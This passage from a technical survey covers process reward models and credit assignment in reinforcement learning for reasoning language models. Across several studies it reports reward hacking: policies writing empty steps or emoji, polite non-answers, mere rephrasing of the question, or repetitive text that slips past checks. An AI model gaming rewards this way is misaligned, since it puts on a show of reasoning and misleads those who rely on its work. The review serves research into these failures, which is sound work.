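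PRMs have two uses. One is to choose among finished answers. The policy writes perhaps 100 answers to a question, the PRM scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change. This use needs a single score for each answer, often the lowest step score or, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), the product of all the step scores. Steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a minimum of 0.1 and a product of 0.081. The product penalises length, so a sound solution with 20 steps scored 0.95 each has a minimum of 0.95 but a product of 0.36.

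The other use of a PRM is to supply rewards during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) was an early example. It used a PRM's scores in GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and gave a reward at the end of each reasoning step. A wrong score does more damage in training than in choosing among answers, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever the PRM overrates. When the PRM only chooses among answers, a wrong score can at worst select a bad answer that the policy would have written anyway.

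### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems that a system gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one faulty step.

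The training methods ranged from reinforcement learning on final answers alone, starting with a model given five worked examples in its prompt, to imitation of complete human solutions. In every case, the model wrote 96 answers to each test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

| Training | Chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
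| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then RL on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When trained only on final answers, the model was almost as accurate as when trained on human solutions, and it needed a few tokens of supervision per problem instead of hundreds. But its correct answers more often came from faulty reasoning. In one example, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still got the correct answer, 12.

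The trace error rates are imprecise because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to object, or 31.7% if one objection were enough. The differences among the last four rows are too small to mean much.

To train the PRM, Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution, meaning the first step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. They treated every step before the mistake as correct, and the mistake and every step after it as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

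The outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) also learned to judge steps, although its labels came only from final answers. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps, but with the final-answer labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In such a domain, a reward model that sees enough solutions can learn a lot about earlier steps from a signal at the end of the episode.

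The study's reinforcement learning with the process reward model (PRM) treated each step as a separate episode. The policy wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the candidate with the highest PRM score was added to the solution, and this repeated for up to 15 steps. The policy then learned to imitate the resulting solution. Scores were not summed across steps, so a longer solution earned no extra reward. The step labels gave no clear advantage as a training reward. When the trained models gave a single answer, without selection among samples, the error was 34.4% after training on PRM scores, 35.0% after training on final answers and 31.2% after training on scores from the outcome reward model (ORM).

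### Human labels for harder problems

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that step labels had a clear advantage on MATH, a harder collection of problems. They collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and released them as PRM800K. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. The labels were more effective when active learning was used to choose which solutions to label.

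*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that training a verifier on step labels improved performance by about 8% over outcome supervision. The verifier judges candidate solutions, and the gain came from using it to select answers. The result shows that step labels can produce a better verifier of finished solutions, but not that a policy learns more from step rewards.

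### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, automatically labelled each step by its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model wrote eight continuations from each step to the end of the solution, and a program checked the answers. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any continuation does and 0 otherwise. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

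The hard label is generous to bad steps. In the four-step word problem, a solution that uses the flawed method still succeeds 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$$

so the hard rule would label the flawed method as good more often than not. With four continuations the chance is 0.34. Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency when they checked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels agreed with human judgement on 86% of steps with four continuations, and on fewer when they sampled more. Soft labels came closer to human judgement as the number of samples grew. PRMs trained on either kind performed about equally well at choosing answers, so Wang and colleagues used the hard labels, which were simpler to implement.

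Math-Shepherd chose among 256 candidate solutions by comparing their lowest step scores. With a 70-billion-parameter model from the Llama 2 family, it reached 44.5% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 39.4% for a majority vote. The gap was smaller on the easier GSM8K, where Math-Shepherd reached 93.2% and the ORM 91.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that step scores help less on GSM8K because its solutions are shorter.

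Math-Shepherd also used the step scores as rewards in PPO, the policy gradient method that RUDDER was compared with on Atari games. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH with step rewards and to 31.3% with rewards from an outcome reward model (ORM). On GSM8K, it improved from 77.9% to 84.1% with step rewards and to 81.8% with ORM rewards. Step rewards added about two points over the ORM on each benchmark. The comparison did not include rewards from checking the answer directly.

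Wang and colleagues also found that a process reward model (PRM) can become outdated as the policy improves. Before reinforcement learning, choosing answers by PRM score solved 37.3% of the MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, PRM scoring solved 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. They think the reward model was too weak to judge the improved policy. Selection by small reward models also got worse as the number of candidates rose, since a larger pool contains more answers that a weak model overrates.

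### Correctness, value and advantage

Human labels measure correctness, meaning whether the steps so far contain an error, while continuation labels measure value, the chance of reaching a correct answer from this point. A step's advantage is the change it makes in that chance. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) notes that a model trained to judge complete solutions may overlook where an incomplete one will lead. The word problem shows how far correctness, value and advantage can differ.

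| Step | Correct so far | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2. Chooses the sound method | Yes | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| 3. Writes out the formula for it | Yes | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2. Chooses the flawed method | No | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 4. Gets the right answer by luck after the flawed method | No | 1 | +0.9 |

Writing out the formula scores highest for correctness and value but contributes nothing to success, because its high value comes entirely from the step before it. The step in the last row scores lowest for correctness but highest for value and advantage, so even advantage does not measure whether reasoning is sound.

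Some labelling schemes partly separate a step's contribution from its correctness. *VersaPRM* (2025) labels a step "GOOD" if it is correct and shows a reasonable direction, and "OK" if it is correct but redundant, such as a restatement or a word of encouragement. A process reward model that records only whether the steps so far are correct scores a correct but redundant step as highly as a useful one.

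### Rewarding progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rewarding Progress* that step rewards should be advantages, which measure how much a step changes the chance of success. They found that in reinforcement learning, rewards from automatically labelled process reward models (PRMs) had so far improved on those from outcome reward models (ORMs) by only 1 to 2%. They attributed this partly to the use of values, which measure the chance of success after a step. In their example, a search can keep only two partial solutions. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. Ranking by value keeps the first and discards the second, because the first still leaves a higher chance of success.

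They also proposed calculating the advantages for a separate policy, called the prover, instead of the policy in training. Using the training policy's own advantages as step rewards adds nothing on average, because the policy gradient already contains them, though an accurate estimate could still reduce noise in a small sample. A policy that almost always fails also has advantages near zero at most steps, so they hardly distinguish good steps from bad ones.

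A stronger prover can magnify the difference a step makes to the policy's chance of success, such as a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 on a hard problem. This prover samples K complete answers from the policy and succeeds if any is right. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Answers sampled by the prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Score for the step |
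|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the policy itself) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A prover that succeeds from almost anywhere is as uninformative as one that always fails. On the MATH problems, where many steps start from better positions than in this example, Setlur and colleagues found that a prover with four samples worked best for search with a 2-billion-parameter model, and that two or 32 samples did worse.

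During training, they credit a step with the policy's own expected outcome plus a multiple α of the advantage under the prover μ:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s, a)$$

The second term counts only the change caused by the step itself. If it also counted the changes at all later steps, the prover's estimates would cancel, as potentials do in potential-based shaping, and the choice of prover would not affect the average update. Leaving out the later changes lets the prover influence the update but loses the guarantee that shaping offers, so a step that helps the prover but not the policy earns credit. Setlur and colleagues therefore require a prover that distinguishes the policy's steps well and doesn't rank them too differently from the policy itself.

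Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict the prover's advantages and used it to train policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 11 and 15 points respectively, ending more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards alone. Matching the accuracy of outcome-reward training took about one-sixth as much training. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, although both soon became stronger than it. They attribute the gain mainly to exploration. A failed solution can still contain a step that made progress, and their method makes that step more likely, whereas an outcome reward penalises the whole solution.

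A policy rewarded at each step with the value under a strong prover learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem as easily from the rephrased question as from the original, so the value of the rephrasing step stays high even though its advantage is zero.

### When step scores became rewards

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found the same kind of failure with an ordinary PRM, which had learned from Math-Shepherd-style continuation labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on a reward for correct answers, then added scores from different reward models. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of MATH problems.

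| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Success only | 30.58% |
| Success and ORM score | 30.57% |
| Success and PRM scores | 11.16% |
| Success and PRM scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Success and PRM scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Success and PRM scores with both | 31.44% |

The outcome reward model (ORM) added nothing, probably because it only estimates what the success reward already measures exactly. The process reward model (PRM) caused reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without doing the intended task. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula" without carrying any of them out, and each scored above 0.95. It then wrote single words and an emoji, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Every positive score added to the total, which reached 146.42. A correct answer was worth only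 5, so six empty steps scoring 0.9 each earned more.

A raw step score is a bonus that the policy can collect again and again, like the simulated cyclist's reward for progress. Gao and colleagues propose two remedies that limit the total:

- **Clip** subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so a good step earns nothing and a poor one loses reward.
- **Delta** subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The later scores then cancel, and the process reward from any step to the end equals that step's own score.

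In tests on solutions with artificial repetitions, two simpler remedies, a fixed penalty for each step and averaging over length, could still favour the padded version over the correct solution.

Delta stops later filler from adding to the credit of earlier steps. But because it credits each step with its own score, it can still reward an easy, high-scoring step more than a necessary but risky one. Clip removes much of this preference by treating all scores above a threshold the same. With both methods applied, adding the PRM's scores to the success reward gave the highest accuracy in the table, but the gain over the success reward alone was less than one percentage point.

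### The minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, criticized the way reinforcement learning adds up rewards. In the standard formula, the credit for a step includes all the scores that come after it. Suppose a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, so the third step is probably wrong. Adding a filler step scored 0.9 raises the sum from 1.9 to 2.8 without improving the solution, while the minimum stays at 0.1.

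Cheng and colleagues therefore defined the return from a step as the lowest score from there to the end. Any step after the worst one gets zero. If the filler comes last and there is no discount, the two rules give these returns:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, without filler | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | – |
| Sum, with filler | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Minimum, without filler | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
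| Minimum, with filler | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Summing the scores lets the filler make the wrong step look ten times better, and it favours early steps because more scores follow them. Taking the minimum makes the policy's reward depend on the step most likely to spoil the solution, wherever it occurs. Many systems already used the minimum when choosing among finished answers with PRMs.

In practice, the method multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

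$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The rest of the training code can then add up the rewards as usual. Cheng and colleagues used a T of 0.1, at which the weighted scores in the example sum to 0.1005 without the filler and 0.1008 with it.

The researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three language models on about 8,000 problems. When they used the sum of the step rewards, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25, even with added rewards for correct answers. In the example they analyse, the sum made reasoning steps spent thinking about the problem more likely and steps spent trying to solve it less likely. When they used the minimum step reward instead, training was stable for over 200 training steps and needed about 30% as many as training with final-answer rewards to reach the same accuracy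 on a MATH test.

| Reward, using the minimum for step scores | Average over five tests | AMC23 | Average over the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Final answers only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| PRM only | 49.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| PRM, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

The PRM alone roughly matched final-answer rewards without seeing any correct answers during this training. Combining the two looks much better on average, but nearly all of the lead comes from one contest test, AMC23. The step scores saved a lot of training time, but the evidence that they led to a better final policy is much weaker. The figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show what happened later in each run.

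The run with the PRM alone failed from step 270, when its PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to write replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM processes text from left to right, so it scores such a step highly without information about whether a solution will follow. Using the minimum step score also makes this exploit more attractive, because stopping early avoids the risk of a low-scoring step. A polite reply scored 0.9 has a minimum of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the three-step attempt. With the sum, the attempt would win by 1.9 to 0.9, although summing also rewards padding. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent the failure.

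Another failure arose when the baseline, the average that the method subtracts from the reward, was calculated per step. This penalised answers with many steps, so the policy learned to put everything into one step, which left the PRM no separate steps to score. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by calculating the baseline per token. In a further run with doubled process rewards, long and repetitive answers began to pass the final-answer check at training step 361, and training collapsed four steps later. The PRM could not detect these answers either, because its training data contained no such repetition.

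Summing is probably not the whole explanation, because Math-Shepherd also gave a reward at the end of every step and used PPO, yet improved its policies. It limited texts to 512 tokens, which may have left little room for padding, whereas Cheng and colleagues allowed 8,192. DeepSeek had meanwhile listed PRMs among the unsuccessful attempts in its work on R1, a reasoning model it trained on final answers.

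### Learning the weakest step from final answers

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, used the idea of the weakest step to train the PRM itself. They wanted to score the correctness of steps without human step labels. Continuation labels measure what is likely to happen after a step, not whether the step is correct.

The process reward model (PRM) built by Jia and colleagues estimates, after every step, the probability that the solution so far contains an error. Because one wrong step makes a solution wrong, they tried training the PRM by comparing the highest of these probabilities with whether the final answer was wrong. The PRM stopped distinguishing between steps and became an outcome reward model (ORM), because it could predict the outcome after the last step, when it had seen the whole solution, and give a meaningless constant after every other step.

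They replaced the maximum with a weighted average:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Steps with a higher estimated risk of error have more weight, but every step has some, so the early ones still affect the PRM's training. This weighting nearly mirrors that of Cheng and colleagues, but uses error probabilities instead of quality scores. As α approaches zero, the weighted average approaches the maximum, while a large α gives all steps similar weight. Jia and colleagues prove that for a small enough α, only the true labels minimise the training loss. The proof requires that every correct beginning appears often enough in error-free solutions. If a correct beginning appeared only in failed solutions, the final answers would provide no evidence that it was correct.

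The proof also assumes that the label for the whole solution is accurate. In the experiments, that label came from the final answer, so if the flawed method happened to reach the right answer, the solution would count as error-free. Uesato and colleagues had found that such cases are not rare when a policy learns from final answers alone. Jia and colleagues report that their PRM located errors and chose among answers better than other PRMs trained only on final answers. They did not test it as a reward for training a policy.

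### How reliable the scores are

Two benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench, test process reward models (PRMs) directly. ProcessBench requires a model to find the first wrong step in a solution. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites the ProcessBench paper's finding that existing PRMs usually failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. The PRMs also did worse than general language models that were only prompted to criticise each step.

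The PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained had an average F1 score of 57.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best previous result for a PRM as of April 2025, 56.5. It also did well at choosing among finished answers, reaching 62.6% on MATH problems with 1,024 candidates each, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. Choosing only requires that good solutions tend to score higher than bad ones. When the PRM was used as a reward, training pushed the policy toward solutions that the PRM mistakenly scored highly, and the PRM failed without checks of final answers.

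More recent papers still treat the reliability of learned step verifiers as a problem. *BioPRM* (2026), which grades the steps of laboratory protocols, cites both benchmarks as evidence of these verifiers' limits. *VeriGate* (2026) argues against using scores from process reward models (PRMs) as the main reward, because PRMs learn from imperfect labels and may have to score unfamiliar text as the policy changes. Outside mathematics, defining a correct step can also be hard. *PRO-Step* deals with systems that look up documents while they reason, where a step can be logically valid but unsupported by the documents.

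One response is to replace the learned judge with a program wherever possible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each step against declared rules about its inputs and outputs, so it needs no step labels. It also mentions recent work that uses formal verification tools to train PRMs. But a step can follow every rule and still contribute nothing, like the formula in the word problem. Zhang therefore regards PRM scores as predictions that stand in for credit until someone tests them, either against continuations from the same point or by changing the step and seeing whether the outcome changes.

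## Training on the final answer alone, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained without a process reward model (PRM). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, later published in *Nature*, that a language model could learn to write long chains of thought from rewards for correct final answers. Until then, verifiers trained on step labels had performed better, which suggested that reasoning needed feedback on each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still calls it "notable and surprising" that R1 needed no PRM. Zhang calls this kind of training a breakthrough that made credit assignment an explicit problem, since a single reward now had to cover thousands of tokens.

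### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest test was a first version called R1-Zero. The researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to continue text. They skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, and so might limit what the model would try.

The reward had two equally weighted parts. For the accuracy part, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer or ran the model's code on test cases. The format part only required the model to put its reasoning between two tags. Neither part rewarded the content of the reasoning. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

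At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit later raised to 65,536. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. The answers grew longer, and the model more often checked its work and tried other approaches, although neither habit was directly rewarded.

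How well the method worked depended on the starting model. When Guo and colleagues tried it early on with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer.

It also left the style of the reasoning open. R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. For R1, the researchers therefore added fine-tuning on readable examples and a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance. They also used learned models of human preference for general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. R1 reached 79.8% on AIME, but because its training included these additions, R1-Zero is better evidence of what a model can learn from rewards for final answers.

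Guo and colleagues gave three reasons for not using process reward models (PRMs). Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, they wrote that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training process. They found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, but of limited benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning given the extra computation. They added that the approach might still work despite their failures. R1-Zero's result shows that rewarding final answers can be enough when a program can check them, though accurate step rewards might have done as well or better.

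### How GRPO assigns credit

DeepSeek trained both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. For each question, the policy writes a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token in the answer receives this same number. Suppose a group has eight answers, four correct with a reward of 1 and four wrong with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Every token of a correct answer gets +1 and every token of a wrong answer gets −1, whether it is the first word or the last digit. (Some programs divide by n − 1 when they calculate the standard deviation, which makes these values ±0.94.)

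This is the uniform rule from the word problem, with an added division that depends on how many answers succeed.

| Correct answers out of eight | Each token of a correct answer | Each token of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a strong effect, while a group in which all answers succeed or all fail provides no learning signal. Some later versions of GRPO discard such groups.

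In a single answer, most of this credit is undeserved. As with the uniform rule, it becomes useful when training averages over many answers. The average credit approaches +0.8 for the sound method, −0.8 for the flawed one and zero for any wording of step 3. After 100 answers with the same wording, that wording's average is typically within about 0.1 of zero. The random changes to the wording largely cancel, and the changes in favour of the sound method add up.

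Small effects take far longer to emerge. If one of two equally common phrases leads to success 50.5% of the time and the other 49.5%, their average credits are +0.01 and −0.01. The noise in a single answer's credit is about 1, so averaging it down to 0.01 takes about 10,000 answers containing the phrase. R1-Zero generated millions of answers but rarely repeated a sentence. Habits such as checking a calculation do recur across questions, and the averaging can work on them too because all questions share the same network parameters. Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that still works for shorter episodes.

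### Shared beginnings act as steps

Some of this averaging happens within a single group. Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (ICML 2026) that GRPO with final-answer rewards is equivalent to training with a certain kind of step reward whenever some answers in a group begin with the same text.

Suppose all eight answers restate the word problem identically. Four then choose the sound method and four choose the flawed one, and the wording of this choice is identical within each group. After that, all the texts differ. Three of the answers using the sound method succeed, as does one using the flawed method.

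| Shared text | Answers | Correct | Sum of GRPO advantages | Step reward | Advantage from the step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Choosing the sound method | 4 | 3 | +2 | 0.75 | +0.5 |
| Choosing the flawed method | 4 | 1 | −2 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The step reward is the share of correct answers among those that begin the same way. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the last column. A shared token has the same gradient in every answer that contains it, so only the sum of its advantages matters. Giving the sound method an advantage of +1 three times and −1 once changes the policy as much as giving it +0.5 four times.

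The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight, whereas the original GRPO gives less weight to each token of a longer answer. It also assumes that each batch is used for a single update, so that the policy being updated is still the one that generated the answers. R1-Zero met the second assumption only approximately, because DeepSeek divided each set of 8,192 answers among 16 successive updates.

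Sullivan and Koller then checked how often answers overlap while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. In all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six answers, and in all 1,100 groups of 36, at least two answers agreed for longer than the rest. This test is easy to pass, since one extra token is enough. The shared portion of the text also grew sharply as accuracy levelled off, which is more telling.

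The theorem describes the same update in another way, so it adds no information to the eight outcomes. The step rewards are rough estimates from a few samples. In the example, the estimate is three successes out of four, while the true chance is 0.9. Once an answer no longer shares its text with any other, all its remaining tokens are again credited with the final result. The step rewards also measure value relative to the start, so if the four answers with the sound method also shared the formula at step 3, the formula would get +0.5 even though it contributed nothing.

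Sullivan and Koller consider it a flaw that GRPO changes the probability of one of these steps more strongly when more answers share it. In their example, six answers have an average reward of 0.42. Three of them share a beginning and earn 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.33. GRPO gives the beginning an advantage of −0.22 and counts it three times, so training makes the beginning less likely even though it led to the best answer in the group.

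Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number of answers that share its step. (This λ is unrelated to the decay in TD(λ).) They tested it on a small language model that made four left-or-right choices. One path earned a reward of 1, other paths with the same beginning incurred a penalty, and the rest earned 0.7. When the best path and the penalized paths shared only the first choice and the penalty was −1, policies trained with GRPO never took the best path in the last 50 training steps, while those trained with λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time. The GRPO policies had found the best path early in training but later stopped taking it.

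λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, which covered two language models of about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, each trained in two set-ups. It also reached higher peak performance on held-out problems in less than half as many steps. The differences on individual benchmarks are uncertain. On AIME, for example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 40% with λ-GRPO and 30% with GRPO in one set-up, each with an error margin of about nine points.

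Whether the weighting is a flaw depends on the goal. The policy gradient is supposed to weight a choice by how often the policy makes it, and a beginning that usually fails has a negative advantage under the current policy. Dividing by the number of answers gives rare beginnings more influence, which can help exploration, but the update then no longer follows the gradient of expected return.

### A theorem on outcome and step feedback

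GRPO's equivalence concerns one algorithm. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, under a standard condition, learning from outcomes inherently takes no more data than learning from steps, except for a factor that grows as a power of the episode's length.

Their learner has a fixed collection of finished episodes and knows only the total reward of each. It searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards, added up over each episode, come closest to the known totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and uses any algorithm designed for them. If J(π) is the true expected return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) the return according to the fitted rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ

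$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where H is the number of steps, n the number of episodes, |𝓡| the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". To guarantee the same error for episodes ten times as long, the formula requires 1,000 times as many episodes if everything else stays equal.

The coverage condition is that C(π) must not be too large. It compares how often the new policy π and the policy that collected the data, π₀, take each action in each state:

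$$C(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

Here d is the probability that an episode includes action a in state s. Suppose an episode consists of 20 choices between left and right, and the state is the number of the choice. If the data policy chooses at random and the new policy always goes left, the new policy takes each action at most twice as often as the data policy, so C is 2. But the sequence of 20 left turns occurs only about once in a million random episodes. Researchers had thought that learning from outcomes required data that covered whole sequences like this one.

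Covering single states can be enough because many paths pass through the same state. A fitted reward function might overrate one step and underrate a later one, so that the errors cancel in the total. But if many paths lead into a state and many lead out of it, the errors cannot cancel in every combination, so they show up in some of the totals.

A language model has no such mixing, because its state is the whole text so far and each state can be reached in only one way. In the example, if the state recorded all earlier turns, C would be about a million instead of 2. In their analysis of DPO, a method that trains language models on pairs of better and worse answers, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that when the actions are tokens, coverage of states essentially amounts to coverage of whole texts. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for language models, the case that prompted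 the debate, unless a more compact description of the text can serve as the state.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. It takes the data as fixed in advance, so it does not cover how training finds a first success. "Process supervision" here means only revealing the true step rewards that add up to the outcome. In the word problem, these are zero until the answer, so revealing them would not help. A human label that marks the flawed method as wrong provides information that no final-answer reward contains, because the flawed method sometimes leads to the right answer.

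Another result by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie supports Setlur and colleagues' proposal to use advantages as step rewards. Maximising the sum of the advantages calculated for any fixed policy leads to the same optimal policy as maximising the original reward, because that sum differs from the expected return only by a constant. Rewarding the value after each step has no such guarantee, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie construct cases in which it leads to a worse policy.

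### Signal decay in long chains of thought

GRPO treats all positions in an answer alike. PPO, the older policy gradient method, usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which multiplies later prediction errors by λ for every token of delay. A common setting is λ = 0.95 with no discount. The share of the final reward that directly reaches a token 100 tokens earlier is then

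$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%. For a token 1,000 tokens earlier, it is less than one part in 10²². Guo and colleagues report that R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average for problems from 2024 mathematics contests. Nearly all of such an answer can learn about the result only through the critic, so if the critic is poor, credit again goes to the tokens closest to the reward.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, saw PPO fail in this way at ByteDance. Soon after training began, accuracy on held-out problems fell and answers became much shorter. The rule-based program that checked answers was unlikely to favour short ones, so the team looked for the cause in the advantages.

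Yuan and colleagues found that one cause was the usual practice of initialising the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers and tends to give unfinished text a low score. When it is used as a critic, its value estimate rises with every token just because the answer is nearer completion. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.001 per token. Each token then has a prediction error of +0.001, and with λ = 0.95 the errors after an early token add up to a credit of about 0.02, while the last token gets only 0.001, not counting the reward. The measured advantages also had the largest positive bias at the start of the answer. They attribute the shrinking answers to this bias.

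The other cause was the decay. PPO typically trains the critic with the same λ, so the final reward has little effect on the critic's estimates for early tokens either. Those estimates are trained mostly toward the critic's own later estimates, which may also be wrong.

The remedy, VC-PPO, has two parts. Before the policy starts to learn, the critic trains on answers from a fixed policy until its predictions are stable. While the policy trains, the critic uses λ = 1, so it learns from the undiminished final reward at every token, but the policy uses a lower λ, such as 0.95, because less noise speeds up learning. VC-PPO scored 49.0 on AIME problems, compared with 5.6 for ordinary PPO, and both parts were necessary for the best results.

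Yuan and colleagues also argue that using any critic with the policy's lower λ adds no bias to the policy gradient. This is true of the current state's estimate, which is subtracted, but the advantage also contains estimates for later states, and these mislead the policy if they are wrong. In the word problem, a critic that preferred the flawed method gave negative credit to the sound one at λ = 0.5. The lower λ is safe for the policy only because the rest of the remedy makes the critic accurate.

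DeepSeek got a similar result with a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, but nearly as well at λ = 1. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate before that token, so the reward counts in full however far the token is from the end. If the critic is accurate, steps 1 and 2 of a successful run by the sound method each get a credit of 0.5, and steps 3 and 4 each get 0.1 because success was already likely by then.

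Guo and colleagues still preferred GRPO because a critic is usually about as large as the policy and needs extra tuning. They also doubted that a critic can learn to predict the result of a long chain of thought from its beginning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

### Training only on uncertain tokens

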